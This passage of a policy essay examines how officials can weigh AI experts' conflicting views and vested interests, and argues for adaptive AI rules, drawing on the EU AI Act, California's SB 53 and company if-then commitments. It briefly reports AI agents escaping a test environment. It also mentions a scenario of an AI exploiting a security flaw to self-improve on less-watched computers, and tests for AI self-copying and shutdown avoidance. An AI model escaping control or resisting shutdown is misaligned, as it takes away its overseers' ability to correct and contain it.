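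People engaged in motivated reasoning sincerely believe the position they have talked themselves into, whereas a lobbyist who argues against audits while privately thinking they work is misrepresenting their view. An official might catch the lobbyist by finding a memo that contradicts their testimony, but there would be no such memo from someone who believes what they are saying.

Kunda's point about justification suggests that motives matter most where evidence is thin, as it is for much of the AI debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI's risks. When optimists and pessimists clashed over existential risk, about 40% of their basic disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts and only 19% concerned present facts. It is much easier to talk oneself into a convenient forecast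 for 2060 than into a convenient belief about last year's test results, though the study makes no claim about speakers' motives.

### What an expert's position predicts

In the podcast data, a speaker's profession is also associated with their outlook. The odds that an industry leader's conclusion was optimistic rather than pessimistic were about 2.2 times an academic's, or 2.8 times after adjusting for topic. Technical staff in industry were also less pessimistic than academics. The host chose the guests, and they were speaking in public, so these ratios may not hold for the professions as a whole.

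In two other cases, the people who would bear the cost of a rule also liked it less. Private-sector respondents to the 2024 thresholds survey were less supportive of compute thresholds than other respondents were, and several companies asked the White House not to make testing mandatory.

People outside companies may also engage in motivated reasoning. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the XPT tournament, which changed few minds. They write that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Participants who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range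 forecasts.

The extreme long-range forecasts can be explained without motivated reasoning, since someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable AI should worry more about later decades. The misjudgement of other people's views is harder to explain that way, but it may come from spending a lot of time with people who agree, which could bias someone even without money at stake.

### What funding does to research

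Researchers have measured the effect of interests most thoroughly in medicine. A 2012 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, pooled 48 studies of industry funding. Industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as other research to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If half of independent trials had positive results, about two-thirds of industry-funded ones would. The difference arose possibly because some industry-funded papers drew conclusions that their data didn't justify. The two groups did not differ in other measures of quality, such as the risk of bias, so an official who checked only a trial's methods might have missed the problem.

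*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 update covering more than 8,000 trials reached similar results. But only five of 11 studies of surgical research found an association between funding and positive results. Companies may also choose to fund trials of the treatments most likely to work, in which case part of the gap reflects good judgement rather than bias.

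Industry money is common in AI research, but its effect on conclusions is less clear. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. It does not assess whether that is a problem. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. Companies may fund better work, but their priorities could still come to dominate what other researchers read.

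A study of social media research comes closer to showing that industry ties affect content. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that researchers did not disclose most of these ties. Research with such ties focused less on the effects of platform-wide features. A company can benefit from this shift in focus even if the researchers' conclusions are correct. The same could happen in AI if company money drew researchers towards, for example, jailbreaks and away from the effects of releasing a model at all.

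These results concern who provides funding, which papers researchers cite and which topics they choose. A study equivalent to the drug comparison would check whether, across many evaluations of similar AI models, evaluators with company funding judged the models safe more often.

### Why an interest doesn't settle the question

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, said on Fridman's podcast that arguments that AI could cause human extinction are unfalsifiable. On the same podcast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, described a specific route to that outcome in which an AI finds a security flaw, reaches a less closely watched group of computers and improves itself there. An official can ask which of those steps researchers could test, and the answer doesn't depend on Andreessen's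 investments or Yudkowsky's reputation.

Experts with a stake in the answer can still provide some information. Suppose a company's expert would dismiss audits 90% of the time if audits don't work and 60% of the time if they do, and would otherwise endorse them. An official who starts with even odds and hears the expert dismiss audits should become 60% confident that they don't work, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the expert instead endorses audits, the official should become 80% confident that they do work, because 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The expert's interest makes a dismissal weaker evidence and an endorsement stronger evidence.

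Company staff may also know things that others don't. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) quote an interviewee who had worked at a leading lab and who said labs are more confident in rapid progress because they have watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptical interviewees said instead that labs depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, and both explanations could be right.

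Academics and safety organisations have interests too. One professor interviewed described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A doctoral student said colleagues might deride someone who raised the possibility of explosive AI progress. A safety organisation would struggle to raise money if its donors stopped worrying about AI. If officials discounted everyone with something at stake, they would have very few knowledgeable people left to ask.

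People's views can also influence where they choose to work. Interviewees at the labs said that firm believers in AI's potential tend to leave universities for the labs. This would create a difference in views between lab staff and academics even if nobody had changed their mind to suit an employer.

It can even be unclear which answer an interest favours. An AI company benefits if investors think its models are extraordinarily powerful and if regulators think they are safe. A critic can therefore dismiss a warning from the company as hype and a reassurance as self-protection. Since self-interest is compatible with both statements, it doesn't explain why the company made one rather than the other.

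### Telling interest from knowledge

People who argue against their own interests are the clearest evidence that interests don't fully determine people's views. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development may lose money if governments slow it down, and the staff who want training to stop altogether may lose more. These cases don't show how many people argue against their interests.

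The value of statements against interest depends on identifying the interest correctly. Amodei's proposals would impose costs on Anthropic, but they could still serve its interest if David Sacks is right that they would hurt smaller rivals more. It is much harder to accuse an engineer of a hidden motive for requesting a halt that would make their own shares worthless.

Comparing what people say in private and in public could reveal pressure from employers. Field and colleagues kept their interviewees anonymous, but they did not compare the answers with the same people's public statements. A survey could tell a randomly chosen half of its respondents that their names would appear beside their answers. If company staff opposed audits more often when named, that would suggest some were protecting their jobs. This test would detect people who hide their views, but not motivated reasoning, because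 someone who has sincerely adopted a convenient belief would repeat it in private.

A change of job is more promising, because it can alter a person's incentives without changing most of what they know. In the interviews, current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while the four former lab researchers had mixed views. The former researchers may have felt freer to doubt after leaving, or may have left because they already had doubts. Distinguishing these explanations would require answers from the same people before and after they move. LEAP could collect these whenever a panel member changes employer.

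Accuracy is the test with the most data on AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the XPT's 2022 forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions. Superforecasters and subject experts both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The experts' higher expectations for AI were therefore not just enthusiasm for their own field.

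The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They had expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. One simple explanation for both the AI and climate results is that experts tend to expect rapid progress in the technologies they study, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

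Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore give no reason to think that either side of the debate about extinction is more biased. However, skill at forecasting two or three years ahead may have little to do with skill at forecasting 2100.

### Eight weeks of argument

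To find out why people disagree about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI study and debate it together in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts from the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI.

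Participants read background material, debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they summarised each other's views. They also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

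| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of estimates, after | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |
| Median year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Median chance of severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

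After eight weeks, every sceptic was still less worried than every member of the concerned group. The two groups' estimates had converged slightly, but little of this came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to receive from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The gap doesn't seem to come from either group being ignorant of the other's arguments. When each group listed the other's best arguments, the lists mostly matched what the other group had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is the better description, because people can recite an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants thought the other group had misunderstood them.

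Financial interest doesn't explain the disagreement well either. Superforecasters had no obvious financial reason to play down AI risk. Financial interest is harder to rule out for the concerned group. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended or approved the group's subject experts, some of whom may have built careers on the belief that AI is dangerous. Yet nobody in the group raised their estimate, and more than half lowered it.

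Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the groups have different worldviews. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and thought many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something much smarter than themselves.

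The groups also trusted different people. News that alignment researchers had changed their minds by 2030 would have been one of the most informative possible developments for the concerned group, but would have made no difference to the median sceptic. Participants probably saw a change of mind among people they respected as a sign of new evidence, which is a sensible way to learn, but loyalty to their own group would produce much the same answers.

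Worldview and interest partly overlap as explanations. Rosenberg and colleagues think the different styles of reasoning may come from knowledge, training, personality and social incentives, but they can't tell from their study how much each contributes. For example, someone who wants their colleagues' approval might learn from them to trust theoretical arguments.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their academic opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

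In practice, officials may find that new events narrow the disagreement more than further debate does. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than theory would. However, no single crux would narrow the gap much. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants' answers implied that learning the result would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, which was a related kind of demonstration. Asking the same 22 people the original questions again now would show whether they respond to events as they expected to.

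### What officials can do without judging motives

Officials usually can't tell whether an expert's opinion comes from knowledge, worldview or vested interest, but they can arrange a consultation so that the difference matters less.

A first step is to make every expert disclose their interests in the same way. Casper and colleagues report that a 2024 paper by Bommasani and his colleagues had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks. These ties don't weaken the paper's argument, but readers who knew about them might have wanted to examine it more closely. A useful disclosure form would cover shares as well as employers, because a former employee who holds shares may have more money at stake than a current employee. It would also cover grants from advocacy groups and the foundations that support them,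 because company money isn't the only source of bias.

A second and possibly more important benefit of disclosure is that it helps researchers measure the effect of industry money. Medical researchers could do this because most trial reports name their funders. If AI experts and evaluators also named theirs, researchers could eventually compare their conclusions by funding source, and officials would no longer have to guess how much to discount them.

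A panel of five company employees and five campaigners may still be unbalanced, because the two groups' biases may differ in size and so not cancel out when their ratings are averaged. A panel also needs people with relevant skills and little at stake in AI, such as aviation safety inspectors. Officials could let company staff give evidence and answer questions but leave the final ratings to others, so that the panel can use the companies' knowledge without letting them vote on their own obligations. If people with opposing interests agree, as many did on audits in principle, a shared financial motive is an unlikely explanation.

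Officials can also ask for evidence instead of opinions. A company that says audits would delay its products by six months can show how long its own safety tests took for its last three models. A campaign group that says auditors would find dangerous abilities can list the ones that outside testers found and the company missed. Anyone can check these answers, whatever the motives of the people who gave them.

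CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking, for any risk, how strong the evidence is that it will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Analysts can turn the answers into two numbers, "belief" and "plausibility". Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the weight of evidence against it. Suppose an official assigns a weight of 10% to the evidence that a model could help a beginner make a pathogen, and 30% to the evidence that it couldn't. Belief is then 10% and plausibility is 70%. The 60-point gap represents what nobody has yet shown either way, and an expert's interests can most easily influence their judgment there.

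## Treating disagreement as a reason for adaptive rules

An official who can't tell which experts are right can write a rule that changes as the answer becomes clearer. An adaptive rule sets out in advance when and how officials will review it, tighten it or relax it.

The case for adaptive rules is strongest where experts agree on an aim but not on its details, as they often do in the surveys. Nearly all of GovAI's specialists supported audits, for example, but no survey established whether an audit needs a week or three months. A legislature could require audits now, set their length at one month and schedule a new decision in two years. Officials would not have to decide today how much weight each group of experts deserves or whose motives to distrust, because the first audits would show which experts had been more accurate.

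People who disagree about the danger can also support the same conditional rule. Suppose a law makes developers add protections once a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. A sceptic who thinks this is twenty years away expects the law to cost almost nothing until then. Someone who expects it next year thinks the law will arrive just in time. They only need to agree on how to test for this ability, although that can be hard because different tests can suggest different answers. AI outscored virologists on a written test but gave beginners little measurable help in a laboratory.

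An adaptive rule can't settle a difference in values. Two officials who disagree about how much delay a small gain in safety is worth may still disagree after a review, even if both accept all of its findings.

### The parts of an adaptive rule

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that worked this way, mostly in health, safety and the environment. A programme qualified only if officials had committed in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and had a system for gathering new evidence for that review. Five of the 32 initiatives they examined qualified.

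Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies had changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency, by contrast, published studies of how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule.

An adaptive rule can fail at any of several points, so it helps to consider its parts separately.

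| Part | What the law has to settle | Example for an audit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts a review | Two years pass, or an audited model causes a serious accident |
| Evidence | What somebody must collect, and who pays | Flaws that auditors found and the developer had missed; days of delay |
| Reviewer | Who judges the evidence | A scientific panel outside the agency that enforces the rule |
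| Power to amend | Who can change the rule, and how far | The agency may set the length of an audit between one week and three months |
| Expiry | What happens if nobody acts | The rule continues, or it lapses after five years |

The most developed programme that McCray and colleagues found sets US limits on air pollution. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind each limit every five years. It also funded a ten-year research effort on airborne particles, timed to inform the reviews. The agency has tightened some limits, relaxed others, and changed which particles it measures. It moved from all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to disease. A review of an AI rule might similarly replace training compute with a better measure of danger, as well as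 changing the threshold.

In air safety, accidents trigger reviews of the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and then recommends changes. It can't impose them, but the authorities have carried out more than 80% of its recommendations. Congress separated the board from the transport department after critics alleged that officials had resisted its advice on faulty DC-10 cargo doors.

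All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. In the leading cases, outsiders such as Congress imposed this arrangement on the agencies. Officials told the researchers that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones, and an agency that changes its position may look weak. McCray and colleagues also speculate that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that campaigners fear having to fight richer opponents again at every review.

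### Revision powers in the EU

The AI Act requires the European Commission to keep the EU's compute threshold up to date but sets no deadline for doing so. Article 51 says that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary. A delegated act lets the Commission change a detail of a law without proposing a new one. Bertuzzi found no commitment to an update by April 2026, and the published text of the Act still gives 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers did set a deadline for a different task in the Act's 2026 amendments, which oblige the Commission to adopt delegated acts on the overlap between the AI Act and product safety laws by 2 August 2027.

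Article 112 requires a yearly review of the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI, with broader reviews of the Act due from 2028. The first yearly review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force.

The European Commission's evidence was thin and dated. It examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that relies mostly on news coverage, the most recent from May 2025. The incident summaries were so brief that the Commission avoided giving precise proportions for most categories. Most of the member states it consulted thought changing the lists would be premature because enforcement had not begun. The Commission identified one likely gap in the bans, for AI that makes sexual images of children or of real people without their consent.

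The EU has since closed that gap with a ban, which lawmakers proposed without waiting for the review that was supposed to advise them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states' governments included a ban in their negotiating position in March 2026, two months before the report, and the European Parliament proposed its own version. The ban was part of a broader law amending the AI Act and took effect on 2 December 2026.

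The same law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. Most of these duties will now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gained time. The postponement was not planned adaptation, because nobody had yet seen how the duties worked in practice.

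The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has an even looser arrangement. The AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage revisions as appropriate, particularly as technical standards emerge. But the European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models and was pointing companies to the code instead. The standards, which are the most likely prompt for a revision, are therefore probably years away. The code is also voluntary, so a company that disliked a stricter version could refuse to sign it.

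### Yearly reviews in California

California's SB 53 has the opposite weakness to the EU's compute threshold, because it sets a date for review but gives the reviewer no power to amend the rules. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue over $500 million. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators replaced this power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

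The first report is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's register of required reports does not yet list one. The review has therefore not changed any definition.

SB 53 does more to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this evidence as a basis for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information that the government can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report adds that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

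California is also setting up a system to certify auditors before it requires any audits. Legislators had removed from SB 53 a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In September 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that Governor Newsom had signed new bills on independent audits. The bills create a certification scheme for auditors, with a registry due to be fully operational by January 2029, according to *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* (de Boer). Certifying auditors first fits the views of respondents to the 2024 thresholds survey, who wanted auditors to be accredited. But the bills don't require an audit of any model, so the state would need another law to make developers use the auditors it certifies.

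### Companies' if-then commitments

Some AI companies have written adaptive rules for themselves. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model gains a dangerous ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place or stop until it does. Anthropic published an early set in September 2023. These commitments have affected at least one release. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make biological weapons.

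In February 2026, however, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Competition makes such promises hard to keep. Anthropic had written the trigger for a pause, judged the evidence and kept the power to amend the rules. A defender could call the change a revision based on experience, which adaptive rules are meant to allow, but outsiders had no independent finding that could show whether Anthropic had changed its view of the facts or only its willingness to accept the consequences of pausing.

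An if-then rule written into law would also bind a company's rivals, and no company could cancel it alone. SB 53 is a small step toward this. A large developer can still weaken its published safety framework, but if it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Ten years of an audit rule

The earlier audit rule, which costs $100m a year and is equally likely to prevent $20m or $400m of harm, illustrates what a review can be worth. Suppose officials plan for ten years, evidence shows which figure is right after two, and repeal is free.

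A permanent rule has an expected net gain of $110m a year, or $1,100m in total. If officials wait two years and then decide, they gain nothing at first. After that they adopt the rule only if it works, for an average of $150m a year over eight years, or $1,200m. If they adopt it now and review it after two years, they get both benefits:

2 × $110m + 8 × $150m = $1,420m

The next table shows what happens when one of the assumptions fails.

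| Policy | Evidence arrives, repeal is free | Evidence never arrives | Evidence arrives, repeal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | $1,100m | $1,100m | $1,100m |
| Wait two years, then decide | $1,200m | $880m | $1,200m |
| Adopt now, review after two years | $1,420m | $1,100m | $1,100m |

If evidence never arrives, the review changes nothing and the adaptive rule is worth the same as a permanent one. Waiting is worse, because officials lose two years of expected benefit and then decide knowing no more than when they started. This delay is worth $880m if they adopt the rule at that point, but nothing if they keep waiting for evidence.

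If repeal fails, waiting is the best policy, because it is the only one that avoids a permanent mistake. But the adaptive rule can be better even if repeal is uncertain. If *p* is the probability that officials can repeal a rule that has proved wasteful, adopting now is worth $1,100m + *p* × $320m, which is more than the $1,200m from waiting whenever *p* is above about 31%.

The table also assumes that evidence arrives whether or not the rule is in force. If evidence came only from applying the rule, waiting would be worth $880m at most, and adopting now would still be worth $1,420m. McCray and colleagues make the related point that researchers and their funders have little reason to study a rule that everyone regards as permanent.

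Adding an expiry date to guard against failed repeals can make things worse. Suppose the evidence is clear after two years, but the legislature passes the right bill only half the time. The expected gain is $1,260m if the audit rule continues by default and $820m if it lapses by default, because losing a good rule costs $300m a year while keeping a bad one costs $80m. Expiry dates suit rules that would cost more to keep if bad than to lose if good, such as an expensive restriction that is probably unnecessary.

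### Harm that nobody can undo

A review after two years can't prevent a disaster in the first year. In the example, waiting would lose its $100m advantage over a permanent rule if there were even a 1% chance during those two years of a $10bn disaster that audits would have prevented. Some decisions also can't be reversed, even if no harm has occurred yet. A government can end a three-month hold on a model's release at any time, but it can't undo the publication of the model's weights.

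Expert disagreement is a good reason to start with the stricter version of a rule and relax it as evidence comes in. Many of the people who worry most about AI would find that easier to accept than a promise to tighten the rule later. But a strict rule can delay useful products, and it may prevent the experience that would justify relaxing it. The NTIA made that argument in 2024 when it chose monitoring over restrictions on open weights.

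Even if a rule can be changed later, starting strictly also means that officials still have to decide whether an irreversible disaster is likely enough to justify the initial burden. That decision may rest on the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy, although an adaptive rule limits how long a mistaken estimate can do damage.

### Revision under pressure from industry

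Each review gives companies another chance to lobby, and California's experience suggests they will use it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. The California Assembly (2025) analysis attributes several changes to opponents' concerns, including removing the audit requirement and raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million.

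Industry groups want to influence revisions in Europe too. Euronews (2025) reported that the CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay to the AI Act but complained that the EU had missed a chance to raise the "outdated" compute threshold. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, called the EU's strategy "deregulate to accelerate" and said it would harm consumers. But the CCIA's support doesn't make a revision wrong. Yoshua Bengio, who has no obvious commercial reason to agree, also wanted the threshold revised.

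Making rules permanent doesn't stop companies from weakening them. Companies weakened SB 53 before its first review, and a permanent law would have made those concessions harder to reverse. A better protection is to separate assessing the evidence from deciding the rules, as the US air pollution programme does. An independent body publishes its findings first, and officials who then depart from them must do so publicly. A law can also limit how far an agency may relax a rule without returning to the legislature.

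Finding independent reviewers may be difficult because few people have the necessary skills. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California agency that receives SB 53's incident reports. They took these jobs after working on the report, which discloses the moves. A review panel would have to recruit from much the same group, so it would need rules on where members may work afterwards.

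### Uncertainty for companies

Companies have to hire people and build systems to comply with a rule, and revising the rule can waste that work. The EU's amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, 25 days before many of the high-risk duties would have started. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that slower rivals could put off spending. Companies that expect delays also have a reason not to prepare for the next deadline.

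If repeal in the ten-year example wasted $200m of companies' preparations, the adaptive rule's average value would fall by $100m, to $1,320m, because repeal happens half the time. Waiting would be better only if the waste exceeded $440m.

The EU's postponement was disruptive largely because the AI Act had not provided for it. A company can plan for a revision if it knows the date, the evidence that officials will consider and the limits of any change. For example, a law could cap audits at three months and require at least a year's notice before any change takes effect. The Act already limits how often a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider whether a model poses systemic risk. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the classification, the developer has to wait at least six months before asking again.

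### Abilities that arrive before the review

AI may change too quickly for yearly reviews. Forecasters in the 2025 biosecurity study expected AI to gain a certain ability after 2030, but it had that ability within months of the survey.

California's timetable is slow even if everyone keeps to it. The legislature could act on the January 2027 report during that year, but an ordinary bill would not take effect until January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the efficiency of AI training often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the law passed would need only about 3 × 10²⁵ by then, well below the threshold. Some risky models are already below it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models fell outside the law even though US government tests had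 found them much easier to hijack than leading American ones.

A threshold could be adjusted automatically between reviews using a published measure of efficiency, but lawmakers would first have to agree on which way it should move. It should fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but rise as developers use more compute if the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models. France, Germany and the CCIA want the threshold to rise, while the Reason Foundation's warning that capable models could fall below the limit supports lowering it. Fixing the aim and revising the details works only if the law states the aim precisely enough to show which revisions would serve it.

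Events can also trigger a review before its scheduled date, as in air safety. A serious incident or a test result could start a review immediately, and a temporary safeguard could apply until the review ended. This requires enough staff to respond. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026.

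Faster reviews may not be enough if AI begins to automate its own development, a possibility that Ziosi and colleagues say California will have to address. Officials would then need to slow the technology as well as speed up the reviews. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes would give a reviewer time to examine each model before its successor exists, but only if the tests, the staff and the power to act were already in place.
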